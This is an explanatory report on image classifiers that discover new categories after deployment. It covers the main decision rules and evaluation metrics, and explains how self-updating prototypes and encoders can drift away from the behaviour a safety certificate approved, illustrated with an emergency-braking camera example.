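# AI models that learn new categories after deployment, and why their certificates go out of date

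## What it means for a deployed model to learn a new category by itself

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, and most classifiers can return only the categories their developers taught them before release. Category discovery is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove this limit. A discovery model starts with some known categories and then receives unlabeled pictures, including some from categories it was never taught. It has to sort the familiar pictures correctly and group the rest into new categories. Some of these models also change themselves as they process new pictures. This is a problem in safety-critical work, because the approval applied to the model as it was before the changes.

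Suppose a car's forward camera is approved to trigger emergency braking for passenger cars, pedestrians and bicycles. Real approvals are much like this. The first version of *UN Regulation No. 152*, which sets rules for automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans, took effect in January 2020 and covers collisions with a passenger car or a pedestrian. According to a draft text from the European Commission, a later series of amendments also covers bicycles. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* covers the same three types of collision. Now a three-wheeled electric cargo cycle with a tall closed box pulls out in front of the car. The approval does not list this kind of vehicle. The software behind the camera can respond in four ways.

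An ordinary classifier has to put the cargo cycle in a known category, because its last step computes a score for each category on its list and returns the one that scores highest. It labels the cargo cycle a car or a bicycle, and perhaps switches between them from frame to frame. Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that the system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. Pedestrians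 were not a new category, so the case illustrates wrong classification more than novelty. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road.

The software could instead flag the cargo cycle as unknown. Researchers call this open-set recognition, or out-of-distribution detection in its more general form. Flagging may be enough for braking, since a car can slow down for an unidentified object. But He, Liu and Han (2025) point out in *Category Discovery* that these methods do not group what they flag. The software would therefore still flag the hundredth cargo cycle as unknown.

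Grouping unfamiliar things goes further than noticing that they are unfamiliar. *On-the-fly Category Discovery*, by Du, Chang and colleagues, gives the example of someone who has never seen a hedgehog. After seeing several pictures, this person can tell that the animals differ from every familiar creature and that they belong together, without knowing the word. A model can do this without changing. The paper's method converts each picture into a string of twelve zeros and ones and groups pictures that have the same string, so two cargo cycles seen a month apart can end up in the same group even though the model stored nothing about either.

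Finally, the software can add the group to the model as a new category, which is the only step that changes the model itself. From then on, the model compares each new object with "cargo cycle" just as it does with "bicycle". The word "discovery" covers grouping and this last step, but not forcing or flagging.

### The parts of such a model

The encoder is the part of the model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, called a feature vector. Developers train the encoder to give similar objects similar vectors, which lets the rest of the system work with distances and angles between vectors instead of pixels.

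A prototype is a stored feature vector that stands for a whole category. *TALON* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method to build the prototype μ<sub>c</sub> of category *c*, which is to scale every feature vector to length 1, average the vectors of all labelled pictures in the category, and scale the average back to length 1. For a new picture with scaled vector *v*, the similarity to category *c* is the dot product *v* · μ<sub>c</sub>. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system assigns the picture to the category with the highest similarity. If even the highest similarity is too low, it stores *v* as the prototype of a new category instead.

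A label is the name a person attached to a training example. Labels tie the known categories to their meanings, but a category the model created itself has no label to do this. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the outputs for new categories as exchangeable, so "category 4" and "category 5" could swap numbers without any loss.

In this report, a frozen model is one whose weights (the numbers that training sets inside the encoder and classifier) and stored categories both stay the same in use. The research literature often applies the word to the encoder alone. *DP-BOA* (Gu, Teng and He, 2026) proposes a system with a frozen encoder, but the model as a whole is not frozen by our definition, because its list of categories grows and the statistics for each category change with every picture assigned to it.

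### Four research settings

Researchers study discovery under several settings, each a set of rules for what data the model receives and when. Four matter here, and they run roughly from easy to hard.

*Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering* (Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2019) introduced the oldest of these settings, novel category discovery. The developer starts with labelled pictures of known categories and unlabelled pictures that all belong to new ones. The labelled pictures don't show the new categories, but they make it less ambiguous how to group the unlabelled ones. Photographs of vehicles could be grouped by colour, camera angle or type of vehicle, and labelled examples of other vehicles steer the model towards grouping by type. In the road case, this setting assumes that somebody has already picked out every frame that shows an unfamiliar vehicle.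 He et al. call that assumption convenient but unrealistic.

Generalized category discovery drops the assumption that every unlabelled picture belongs to a new category. The unlabelled collection can mix known and new categories, as a month of unsorted road footage would. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to that of an infant looking out of a car who has heard adults name some of the passing objects, such as dogs and cars, but not others, such as cats and bicycles. The method first adjusts the encoder on all the pictures, labelled and unlabelled, then clusters them, keeping each labelled picture in its own category's cluster while letting the unlabelled ones join any cluster.

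Mixing known and new categories creates a difficulty that the older setting does not have. Labels directly correct the model on known categories but not on new ones, so many later classifiers are biased towards the known ones. Wang and colleagues describe a typical failure in which a discovery model assigns many new objects to known categories, as an ordinary classifier is forced to do. In *Video Generalized Category Discovery*, Safaei and Patel (2026) describe the same bias in models that recognise actions in video.

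Papers on generalized category discovery often cite deployment as their motivation. Safaei and Patel observe that new classes may appear once a system is in use, for instance in autonomous driving, and that labelling them by hand is often costly. But the usual experiment is offline, meaning that the developer has all the unlabelled data before training starts. Gu and colleagues object that this does not fit driving, where data arrive continuously and the system must decide at once. A model that learned about cargo cycles offline would learn in the developer's laboratory, and the developer could test it before installing it in any car, so a certifier would see it as an ordinary new version.

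In continual category discovery, the unlabelled data arrives in batches over time. *Grow and Merge* (2022) is an early study of the problem, and *GOAL* (2026) clearly defines the version in which each batch mixes known and new categories. In stage 0 the model trains on labelled pictures of the initial categories. In each later stage it receives one batch of unlabelled pictures, and the number of new categories is either given or estimated. After every stage the experimenter tests the model on all categories so far. For example, cargo cycles might appear in the March batch and delivery robots in the June batch. In June the model must still recognise bicycles, possibly without access to the labelled pictures from which it learned them. He and colleagues also list studies in which each batch contains only new categories, and others in which later batches include some labels. Wu and colleagues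 consider the arrangement too idealised because it still supplies training data for all the new categories at each stage.

In on-the-fly category discovery, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer trains the model only on labelled pictures of known categories. The unlabelled pictures arrive after training, one at a time rather than in batches. *PACO* (2026) specifies that the model must process each input on arrival, with no access to future data and no second pass. This setting is the closest to driving, where a system that sees a cargo cycle has to categorise it before the next frame. Gu and colleagues note that early mistakes can spread, because the model sorts later pictures using a list of categories that already contains the error.

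The order of difficulty is only approximate. On-the-fly rules set when the model must answer, but not whether it changes. The hash-code method of Du and colleagues changes nothing during use, Gu and colleagues change the list of categories, and Wu and colleagues periodically change both the prototypes and the encoder. A frozen on-the-fly model has a harder decision to make than a continual one, but it has no risk of forgetting categories it already knows, such as bicycles.

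All four settings begin with labelled examples of known categories. When people describe such a model as learning "unsupervised", they usually mean that nobody supplies labels after release, but the earlier labels still influence what it learns. Vaze and colleagues argue that the labelled set defines the system of categorisation, since one could label a collection of car photographs equally well by manufacturer, model or variant. Labels that separate cars from bicycles steer a camera towards new categories of about that breadth, so it may not separate two makes of cargo cycle.

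Some systems that learn after release receive labels for new categories. In *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the deployed system detects an unfamiliar object and asks a human co-worker, or another knowledgeable agent, what it is. The system updates the average feature vector for that class only after it gets an answer, so it learns in use but does not define the new category by itself.

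### Where the change is stored

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort deployed systems that adapt by the place where the adaptation sits. They write mainly about general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and they distinguish three levels:

- **Context.** The system accumulates information within one session, as a chatbot does over a conversation, and loses it when the session ends.
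- **External store.** The system writes information to a memory outside the model and reads it back in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
- **Parameters.** The system's own parameters change in response to experience, and the change persists.

Their formal description covers all three. The system draws its output for an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *s*, *x*), where *s* is the system's internal state, including any memories and weights. In a frozen system *s* keeps its starting value, so the distribution of outputs depends on *x* alone. In the others *s* can change, so the distribution for the same picture can change over time.

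A growing list of prototypes seems to be both an external store and part of the classifier. It is built like a store, since the system writes entries to it, the entries persist, and the encoder does not change. Gu and colleagues' system is a fairly pure example. For each category, it keeps a count, an average vector and a record of how the members spread around that average. But the boundary between an external store and the parameter level is blurred. Pacchiardi and colleagues place systems that update a retrieval index (the searchable list from which a language model fetches documents) over time at the parameter level, and a prototype list is much like such an index. The list also acts as a classifier. When Wu and colleagues train their model before release, the final layer holds one set of weights for each known category, and they describe each set as that category's prototype direction.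 Their full system also adjusts the encoder after deployment, so it belongs at the parameter level however the list is classed.

A manufacturer's assurance that "the weights are frozen" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still classifies its approved categories as it did before. Suppose the road camera adds a prototype for cargo cycles, close to the one for bicycles. Some bicycles with large front boxes will now match the new prototype better than the old one, so the camera will stop classifying them as bicycles, a category on its approved list, even though the encoder's weights haven't changed.

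### Certificates and two kinds of drift

A certificate is a formal finding that a specific system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. For the road camera, the certificate would list the hardware and software version, the braking requirements for cars, pedestrians and bicycles, and the test conditions under which the camera met them.

After certification, both the world and the model can change. Input drift is a change in the data the model receives from the world, as when cargo cycles become common, a city repaints its cycle lanes or winter arrives. It affects frozen models as much as any others, and the United Nations text already contains a warning that real conditions may affect a braking system's performance. Model drift is a change in the model's own behaviour caused by its updates. Practitioners sometimes use "model drift" for the falling accuracy of a frozen model in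 a changed world, but here that counts as input drift because the model has stayed the same.

An engineer can distinguish model drift from input drift by holding either the inputs or the model fixed. To test for model drift, the engineer replays a fixed set of recorded road scenes through the current model. If the answers differ from those at approval, the model has changed. The engineer should run this test on a copy, because a model that learns from every input would also learn from the test. To test for input drift, the engineer runs the approved version on this month's footage, provided that somebody has labelled enough of the footage to score the answers.

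When a model updates itself, changes in its inputs also change the model. Wu and colleagues favour this, arguing that a frozen model cannot remain reliable when the categories and statistics of its inputs keep shifting, so it needs periodic updates. Because these updates depend on what each copy encounters, different copies of one released system will diverge, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out. For example, two cars can leave the factory with identical software under one certificate, and a year later the one that drove among cargo cycles has a category that the other lacks.

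## How a model decides that an input belongs to a new category

A car's software adds a cargo-cycle category when a feature vector fits none of its existing categories. An on-the-fly model checks for this with every picture, usually by applying a short rule after the encoder runs. Most published methods match binary codes, apply a cut-off to similarity, or compare probabilities.

Researchers test all of these rules on a collection of bird photographs called CUB-200-2011. In the usual split, the model trains on about 1,500 labelled photographs of 100 species. It then receives about 4,500 unlabelled photographs, one at a time, of those 100 species and 100 new ones. Many of the species look alike, so the model must often tell them apart by small differences.

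### Matching binary codes

SMILE, a 2023 method by Du and colleagues, converts each picture to a string of zeros and ones and puts pictures with the same string in the same category. A small layer after the encoder produces *L* numbers for each picture. The model writes a 1 for each number that is zero or above and a 0 for each negative number. If no earlier picture produced the same string, the model opens a new category. A string of length *L* allows at most 2<sup>*L*</sup> categories, which is 4,096 when *L* is 12. Newer methods outperform SMILE, but most later authors still use it as a baseline.

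This rule puts a boundary wherever one of the numbers changes sign, whether or not there is a gap between the pictures there. With *L* = 2, the vectors (0.05, 0.90) and (−0.05, 0.90) are about 6 degrees apart, but their codes are 11 and 01, so they go into different categories. The vectors (0.05, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.05) are about 84 degrees apart, but both have the code 11, so they go into the same category.

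Training can move vectors away from these boundaries, but it works directly only on the known categories. A plain version of the method produced about 1,500 different codes for some 4,000 birds. Du and colleagues attribute this to variation within a category. For example, a curled-up hedgehog hides its pointed mouth, so a number that responds to the mouth may change sign. SMILE therefore splits the extra layer into two branches during training, one that learns the sign of each number and one that learns its size. After release, the model uses only the signs. With this change, it produced 436 codes for the birds, still more than twice the number of species.

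Prototypical Hash Encoding (PHE), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the binary codes but does not require an exact match. According to Wu and colleagues, each category has several prototype codes instead of one. A picture joins the nearest category if its code differs in few enough digits, so a single changed digit does not necessarily create a new category.

### A similarity threshold

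In TALON, Wu and colleagues drop the codes and instead use the cosine similarity between full vectors and prototypes. The threshold τ is the lowest similarity at which a picture joins an existing category. They set it to 0.7 for DINO, an encoder trained on pictures alone, and to 0.75 for CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures paired with text.

In two dimensions, the cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Suppose the only prototype is for bicycles and points at 0 degrees. An input at 40 degrees has a similarity of 0.77, so the model adds it to the bicycle category. An input at 50 degrees has a similarity of 0.64, so the model opens a new category there.

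The result depends on the order of arrival. If the input at 50 degrees comes first, it creates a new prototype before the input at 40 degrees arrives. The second input is then 10 degrees from the new prototype and 40 degrees from the bicycles, so it joins the new category. Two cars that encounter the same two objects in opposite order can therefore classify one of them differently, even if neither car adjusts its encoder or moves a prototype.

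The circle in this drawing can hold at most seven prototypes that are all more than 45.6 degrees apart. Real feature vectors have many more dimensions. With 768, a common size for these encoders, the limit is so large that the threshold puts no practical cap on the number of categories.

Whether a threshold works depends on how far apart the encoder places its inputs. On a collection of pet photographs, Wu and colleagues found that with ordinary training the average angle between a picture and its own category's prototype was about 65 degrees, while the prototypes were only 28 degrees apart on average. At either threshold, the typical picture would have been too far from its own prototype to match it. They therefore add a margin of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, during training. The training procedure treats each labelled picture as if it were that much further from its true category than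 it is, so the encoder learns to place pictures of the same category closer together. With the margin, the average angle between a picture and its own prototype fell to about 36 degrees, and the average angle between prototypes rose to about 74.

The threshold rule is much older than these encoders. *Generate, Refine, and Encode* (2025) includes a 1970s version, sequential leader clustering, among its baselines. Each category has a leader, and an input can join the category only if it is within a fixed maximum distance of that leader. The hard part is still choosing the cut-off before any new category has appeared.

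Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Creation*, make artificial unknowns by blending two pictures from different known categories. They then alter the blend slightly so that the classifier becomes less certain and its vector moves away from those of known pictures. During training, the threshold gradually shifts towards a point between the similarity scores of the real pictures and those of the blends, while the encoder learns to keep the real pictures above the threshold and the blends below it.

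*PACO* uses known categories as stand-ins for new ones. For each labelled picture, it computes the best match score among the known categories, first with the picture's true category included and then with it removed. It chooses the cut-off that best separates the two sets of scores. It also replaces the single threshold with a sequence of decisions. The model first checks whether the picture clearly belongs to the known categories, clearly does not, or is uncertain. Unless the picture is clearly known, the model then checks whether any stored prototype explains it well enough. If none does, the model either adds the picture to a new category it opened earlier or opens another.

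Both calibrations assume that real new categories will be about as far from the known ones as the stand-ins are. That is reasonable for the birds, since the known and new species come from the same collection. It is less reasonable on a road, where a cargo cycle may be very close to the known categories and a fallen tree very far from them.

### Comparing probabilities

A threshold opens a category whenever the existing options fit badly. Gu and colleagues object that it never checks whether a new category would explain the picture better. Their method, DP-BOA, scores both possibilities and takes the higher score. For a picture with feature vector *z*, the score for existing category *k* is

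*n<sub>k</sub>* × *p*(*z* | *k*)

and the score for a new category is

α × *p*(*z* | new).

The symbols mean the following:

- *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of pictures in category *k* so far, including any labelled ones.
- *p*(*z* | *k*) is the predictive density of category *k*. It is high if vectors like *z* are common in that category and low if they are rare.
- α is a small positive number that plays the part of a member count for a category with no members yet.
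- *p*(*z* | new) is the predictive density of a category the model has not seen. The model estimates it from the known categories.

The weights *n<sub>k</sub>* and α come from a Dirichlet process, a standard statistical model for data with an unknown number of groups. If the categories hold *N* pictures in total, the Dirichlet process gives category *k* a prior probability of *n<sub>k</sub>* / (α + *N*) and a new category a prior probability of α / (α + *N*). The denominators are the same, so the comparison needs only the numerators.

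Gu and colleagues set α to 10<sup>−9</sup>. For a category with 50 members, the weights then favour the existing category by 50 billion to one, so a new category wins only if *p*(*z* | new) is more than 50 billion times as large as *p*(*z* | *k*). Densities in high dimensions often differ by very large factors, and a factor of 50 billion spread evenly over 768 dimensions is only about 1.03 per dimension. Even a category with a single member has an advantage of a billion to one, so most of the advantage comes from α rather than from the category's size.

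The densities also reflect each category's shape. A cosine threshold allows the same angle in every direction around a prototype, whereas DP-BOA uses its record of how widely each category's members spread in different directions. Suppose pictures of bicycles differ mainly in viewing angle, so their vectors form a long, narrow cloud. The model can then accept an input far along the cloud and reject one a short distance to the side.

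A new category has no members from which to learn a shape, so the model bases the category's density, *p*(*z* | new), on the labelled data. It centres this density on the average of all labelled vectors and makes it much wider than that of an ordinary category. With the settings that Gu and colleagues report for the birds, it is about seven times as wide in every direction as the density of a typical species.

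This method takes more computation than comparing codes. On the bird pictures, it needed up to 82 milliseconds per picture on a TITAN RTX graphics card, and a compressed version needed up to 50. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so a car would need faster hardware or have to skip frames.

### Waiting before opening a category

With any of these rules, one odd picture, perhaps just a blurred frame, is enough to open a new category. Some methods wait for more evidence before opening one.

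*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) describes a slower rule for a system that sorts text messages by what the user wants. A message becomes a candidate for a new category only if the classifier gives every known category a low probability, the model's internal representation of the message is uncertain, and the message lies where known messages are rare. If the evidence is inconclusive, the message stays unassigned. The system then groups the candidates and promotes a group to a category only if the group is large enough, tightly packed and low in average uncertainty.

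*Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) also starts from a buffer of several pictures. It discards estimates for known categories if they are based on too few pictures or on low-confidence ones. Its encoder can represent category names as well as pictures, but only known categories have names. Comparing a picture with names for known categories and with other pictures for new ones could bias the decision, so the method stores both kinds of category as visual prototypes.

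A road camera's software could wait until it had seen twenty similar objects before adding a category, because the car can brake for an object that the software has flagged but not yet assigned to a category.

### How researchers score the groups

Because the numbers of new categories are interchangeable, researchers cannot mark a model's answers against a fixed key. They use clustering accuracy, which is the share of inputs grouped correctly under the best one-to-one matching of discovered groups to true classes:

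ACC = max<sub>*m*</sub> (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1[*y<sub>i</sub>* = *m*(*g<sub>i</sub>*)]

Here *N* is the number of test pictures, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true class of picture *i*, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the group the model put it in, and *m* is a matching of groups to classes. The bracket equals 1 if the picture's group matches its true class and 0 otherwise. If the model makes more groups than there are classes, only the largest groups are matched to classes, and every picture in the others counts as wrong.

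Researchers measure accuracy on known and new categories in two ways. For strict accuracy, they match the model's groups to the true classes once, over the whole stream, and then report accuracy separately for known and new pictures. For greedy accuracy, they first split the pictures into known and new by their true labels and then do the matching separately for each part, so the same group can count as correct for a known class in one part and for a new class in the other.

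Suppose a stream contains 60 bicycles and 100 cargo cycles, a new category, and the camera calls all of them bicycles. Greedy accuracy is 100% on both categories. The strict form matches the single group to the cargo cycles, because there are more of them, so strict accuracy is 0% on bicycles, 100% on cargo cycles and 62.5% overall. None of these figures shows that the camera failed to separate cargo cycles from bicycles. Clustering accuracy also does not depend on the names the model assigns, even for known categories, so a safety engineer would also have to check the names it gives known categories against the true labels.

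The greedy and strict forms also give different scores in real experiments. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, five of them known, Du and colleagues report that SMILE scored 99.3% on the known classes with greedy matching and 39.9% with strict matching. They explain that when a known class and a new class fell into one group, strict matching assigned the group to the new class, which had more pictures.

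Greedy and strict scores can differ widely, so it matters which one a table uses. The CLIP version of Zhang and colleagues' model scores 57.8% on the birds by the greedy measure and 42.5% by the strict one. Their table of category counts compares the 57.8% with PHE's 37.6%, which appears to be a strict score. Using the strict score for both models reduces the lead from about 20 points to about 5. All accuracies below are strict.

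### Too many categories or too few

A model over-splits when it divides one true class among several categories, for instance by treating cargo cycles seen from the front and from the side as different things. It over-merges when it puts several true classes into one category. The total number of categories is a rough first sign of which error is more common.

| Method | Rule | Categories on 200 bird species | Categories on 196 car models | Overall accuracy on birds | Source |
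|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE, 12 digits | Binary code | 436 | 343 | 32.2% | Du and colleagues |
| SMILE, 16 digits | Binary code | 924 | 896 | 31.9% | Wu and colleagues |
| SMILE, 64 digits | Binary code | 2,910 | 4,788 | 22.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| PHE, 16 digits | Binary code with tolerance | 318 | 709 | 37.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| TALON | Threshold | 153 | 299 | 45.5% | Wu and colleagues |
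| Learning through Creation | Threshold set in training | 210 | 389 | 42.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PACO | Several calibrated thresholds | 194 | 367 | 49.7% | *PACO* |
| DP-BOA | Probability comparison | 175 | 177 | 53.4% | Gu and colleagues |

With 64-digit codes, SMILE made 2,910 categories from about 4,500 bird pictures, an average of fewer than two pictures per category. Longer codes keep more detail, but they also give each picture more chances to differ from others of its kind. The number of categories also depends on the training labels. When Du and colleagues trained SMILE on the same birds labelled only by family, the number fell from 436 to 308. When the labels gave only the order, a broader group than family, it fell to 81.

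TALON's 153 categories come from the version that uses the CLIP encoder and a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41.4 degrees. Wu and colleagues found that raising the threshold made the model open more categories, with little effect on known ones.

A model can end with close to 200 categories and still have grouped species incorrectly. DP-BOA begins with 100 known species and ends with 175 categories, so it opened 75 categories for 100 new species. At least 25 of the new species therefore have no category of their own, and more if some of the 75 are duplicates. A model could also reach exactly 200 by splitting some species and merging others.

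Gu and colleagues measure over-splitting more directly with a false-birth rate, the share of inputs for which the model opens a category although the true class already has one. On Animalia, a collection of 77 animal species, the rate for DP-BOA stayed below 1.3% and ended at 0.5%. For PHE it fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. Even at 0.5%, a model in a car that processed 10,000 separate objects in a month would open about 50 unnecessary categories.

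### Where the improvements come from

The table compares complete methods, which differ in their encoders as well as their rules. Keeping the encoder fixed gives a fairer test of a rule. Du and colleagues did this in 2023 when they replaced the codes in their plain version with sequential leader clustering. This old distance rule did better than the codes on four of six collections, including the birds, where it scored 28.6% against 21.1%. SMILE did better than both, but it had the additional training.

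Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on their own encoder. A distance threshold that assumed the same shape for every category scored 36.8% on the birds. A threshold on the probabilities that DP-BOA computes for existing categories scored 50.8%, and the full comparison with a new category scored 53.4%. Most of the gain came from better descriptions of the existing categories, and less than three points came from scoring the new category explicitly. When the researchers made every category equally wide in all directions, accuracy fell to 40.4%. The exact value of α had little effect, with overall accuracy staying between 52.4% and 53.5% as α varied from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−12</sup>.

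The encoder can matter more than any of this. Removing the angular margin from its training lowered the score of the method in *PACO* from 49.7% to 23.7% on the birds, and from 67.1% to 6.3% on the known species alone. The encoder also needs to be trained on suitable categories. SMILE scored 32.2% on birds after training on birds, but only 10.5% when Du and colleagues trained it on cars. A road camera whose encoder was trained on vehicles and pedestrians may group a new kind of cycle well but group animals badly.

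No method is the most accurate on every collection. Gu and colleagues published DP-BOA in July 2026 but did not compare it with TALON or the other two threshold methods from earlier that year. Published figures for five collections allow a comparison with the April method in *PACO*, which has higher overall accuracy on all but the bird collection. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 varied classes, the *PACO* method scores 67.8% and DP-BOA scores 33.8%. Some of that gap comes from training, since adding a second training objective to DP-BOA's encoder raised its score to 47.1% with the same decision rule.

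### Known categories against new ones

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how a method's errors are split between known and new categories. Arachnida is a dataset of 56 species of spiders and their relatives, 28 of which the methods had learned from labels. Gu and colleagues report that PHE scored 75.7% on these known species and 12.6% on the new ones, while DP-BOA scored 53.4% and 49.4%. DP-BOA had higher overall accuracy, 50.6% against 37.0%, but was 22 points worse on the known species. If the known categories were pedestrians and bicycles, a certifier would probably not accept that loss in return for higher overall accuracy.

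Because this compares two methods rather than one model before and after learning, it is not evidence that discovery made a model forget. The trade-off is also not inevitable. DP-BOA beat PHE on new categories in all ten collections that Gu and colleagues tested, and in five of them it also beat PHE on known categories, though it did worse on known categories in the other five.

Even that tally depends on whose figures for PHE one uses. On ImageNet-100, Gu and colleagues give PHE 80.2% on known categories and 10.9% on new ones, while Wu and colleagues give it 49.3% and 34.1%. DP-BOA scores 75.8% and 12.7% there, so with Wu and colleagues' figures it would be better than PHE on known categories and worse on new ones, the reverse of the published result.

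Changing one setting within a single method gives better evidence for a trade-off. DP-BOA caps how concentrated the density for a new category can be. Without the cap, the density becomes so concentrated that the model rarely opens a new category. On ImageNet-100, Gu and colleagues found that the uncapped version scored 92.8% on known categories and 3.2% on new ones, while the default cap gave 75.8% and 12.7%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 33.1% without the cap and 33.8% with it, so an engineer who tracked only that figure would have missed the 17-point loss on known categories.

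## How the model updates itself from unlabelled data, and how it drifts

After a discovery model assigns a picture to a category, it can use that picture to update itself. Nobody has checked the assignment, so the model learns from its own guess, called a pseudo-label, as though it were a true label. This is a form of test-time adaptation, the wider practice of updating a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives.

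TALON, the threshold method of Wu and colleagues, gives an answer for each picture immediately but updates itself only after every batch of 64. It then makes both of the usual kinds of change, moving its prototypes and adjusting its encoder.

### How a prototype moves

Suppose the model has assigned *n* pictures from the latest batch to category *j*. It averages their feature vectors and scales the average to length 1, which gives the vector z̄<sub>*j*</sub>. The new prototype is a mixture of the old one and this average, again scaled to length 1:

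μ<sub>*j*</sub> ← normalize((1 − α<sub>*j*</sub>) μ<sub>*j*</sub> + α<sub>*j*</sub> z̄<sub>*j*</sub>)

The step size α<sub>*j*</sub> determines how far the prototype moves:

α<sub>*j*</sub> = η × conf<sub>*j*</sub> × *n* / (*n* + κ)

Here conf<sub>*j*</sub> measures confidence as the average cosine similarity between the *n* pictures and the old prototype. For known categories, Wu and colleagues set the base update rate η to 0.06 and the smoothing constant κ to 32, so the prototype moves at most 0.2% of the way towards a single picture and at most 4% of the way towards a full batch. For new categories they use η = 0.3 and κ = 8, which raises these limits to about 3% and 27%.

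The formula limits the effect of stray pictures. If the model mistakenly creates a category from a blurred frame, few later pictures will join that category, and its prototype will hardly move. But the formula offers less protection against a long run of similar mistakes, because many wrongly assigned pictures close to a prototype raise both *n* and the confidence, just as correct assignments would.

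This kind of update, an exponential moving average, also gradually reduces the weight of the original prototype. If a known category receives full batches with a confidence of 0.9, each update reduces that weight by 3.6%. After 100 such batches, the original prototype makes up about 3% of the mixture.

DP-BOA, the probabilistic method of Gu and colleagues, instead keeps an ordinary running average of each category's members. The *n*th member moves the average by 1/*n* of the distance between them, so each addition matters less as the category grows. But the known bird species start with only about 15 labelled pictures each, so the first few additions have a large effect. DP-BOA also updates its record of how widely the members spread, so pictures wrongly added to a category can widen it as well as shift it.

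The method in *PACO* moves only the prototypes of new categories. As these categories fill up, it lowers its threshold for accepting a picture into an existing category. Keeping the prototypes of known categories fixed rules out the drift described next, though pictures that would have been assigned to a known category can still be assigned to a new one.

### A prototype that drifts away from its own category

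A two-dimensional example shows the effect of a moving prototype. Suppose the known category of bicycles lies between −30 and +30 degrees, with its prototype at 0. The threshold of 0.7 allows up to 45.6 degrees from the prototype, so the model recognises every bicycle. If the model then receives a long run of cargo cycles, all at 40 degrees, it classifies them as bicycles and moves the prototype towards them.

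The table shows how the prototype changes when every batch consists of 64 cargo cycles and the encoder stays fixed. It uses Wu and colleagues' settings for known categories.

| Batches | Prototype angle | Similarity of cargo cycles | Similarity of a bicycle at −30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0° | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5.6° | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10.8° | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 15.5° | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 16.3° | 0.92 | 0.69 |

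At release, the model recognised the bicycle at −30 degrees. In the sixteenth update, the prototype passes 15.6 degrees and the bicycle stops matching it. The model now creates a new category for the bicycle, although no weight in the encoder has changed.

The new category's prototype is at −30 degrees, so every bicycle below about −7 degrees is now closer to it than to the old prototype and moves to the new category. If bicycles are evenly spread over their range, nearly 40% of them change category at once.

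Sixteen batches contain 1,024 pictures, which a camera running at 30 frames per second records in 34 seconds. If the software treated every frame as a separate input, following one cargo cycle through a few sets of traffic lights would fill the sixteen batches. If it counted each tracked object only once, it would need 1,024 different cargo cycles.

The result also depends on the share of real bicycles in each batch. If they make up half of it, spread evenly over their range, the prototype takes about 40 batches to pass the limit. If they make up three quarters, the prototype settles near 10 degrees, below the limit. It eventually passes the limit only if cargo cycles make up more than about 38% of each batch.

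A running average has a different weakness. Starting from 15 labelled bicycles, it would pass the same 15.6 degrees after only 10 cargo cycles. Starting from 1,000, it would need about 620. (This compares only the averages, since DP-BOA does not use a cosine threshold.)

### How the encoder changes

Moving a prototype affects one category at a time, but an encoder update changes how the model converts every picture into a feature vector, including pictures from categories that were not in the batch.

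TALON first turns a picture's similarities to all the prototypes into probabilities. It then adjusts the encoder to lower their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

If the model assigns a picture a 60% probability of being a bicycle and a 40% probability of being a cargo cycle, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. The encoder update therefore moves the picture's vector so that the model gives a more confident answer.

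Two further terms constrain the update. One keeps the average vector of each category's pictures close to that category's stored prototype. The other is meant to stop the averages of different categories from becoming too similar. The prototypes stay fixed during this step.

The first of these terms works only for categories with pictures in the current batch. If no pedestrian appears for a month, the pedestrian prototype remains an average of vectors from an older version of the encoder. When pedestrians reappear, the new encoder may place them away from that prototype.

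### Why confidence is a poor guide

Lowering the entropy makes the model more certain, whether or not it is right. This is easy to show with two categories. Let *d* be the lead of category A's score over category B's, so that the probability of A is *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>). The slope of the entropy is

d*H*/d*d* = −*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)

To lower the entropy, the update moves *d* in the direction of *d* × *p*(1 − *p*), which always has the same sign as *d*, so whichever category is ahead gets further ahead. The true label does not appear in the formula, so if the model has mistaken a cargo cycle for a bicycle, the update makes it more certain of the mistake. The effect is strongest when the leading category has a probability of about 82%. It is zero at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 100%.

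The same problem occurs in the drift example. All 1,024 assignments are wrong, yet the average similarity of the cargo cycles to the bicycle prototype rises from 0.77 to 0.92. An engineer who monitored only this number would think the model was improving.

A well-trained model is usually right more often when it is confident, which is why these methods can work. But that relationship comes from the labelled training data, and it can fail for categories the model was never taught.

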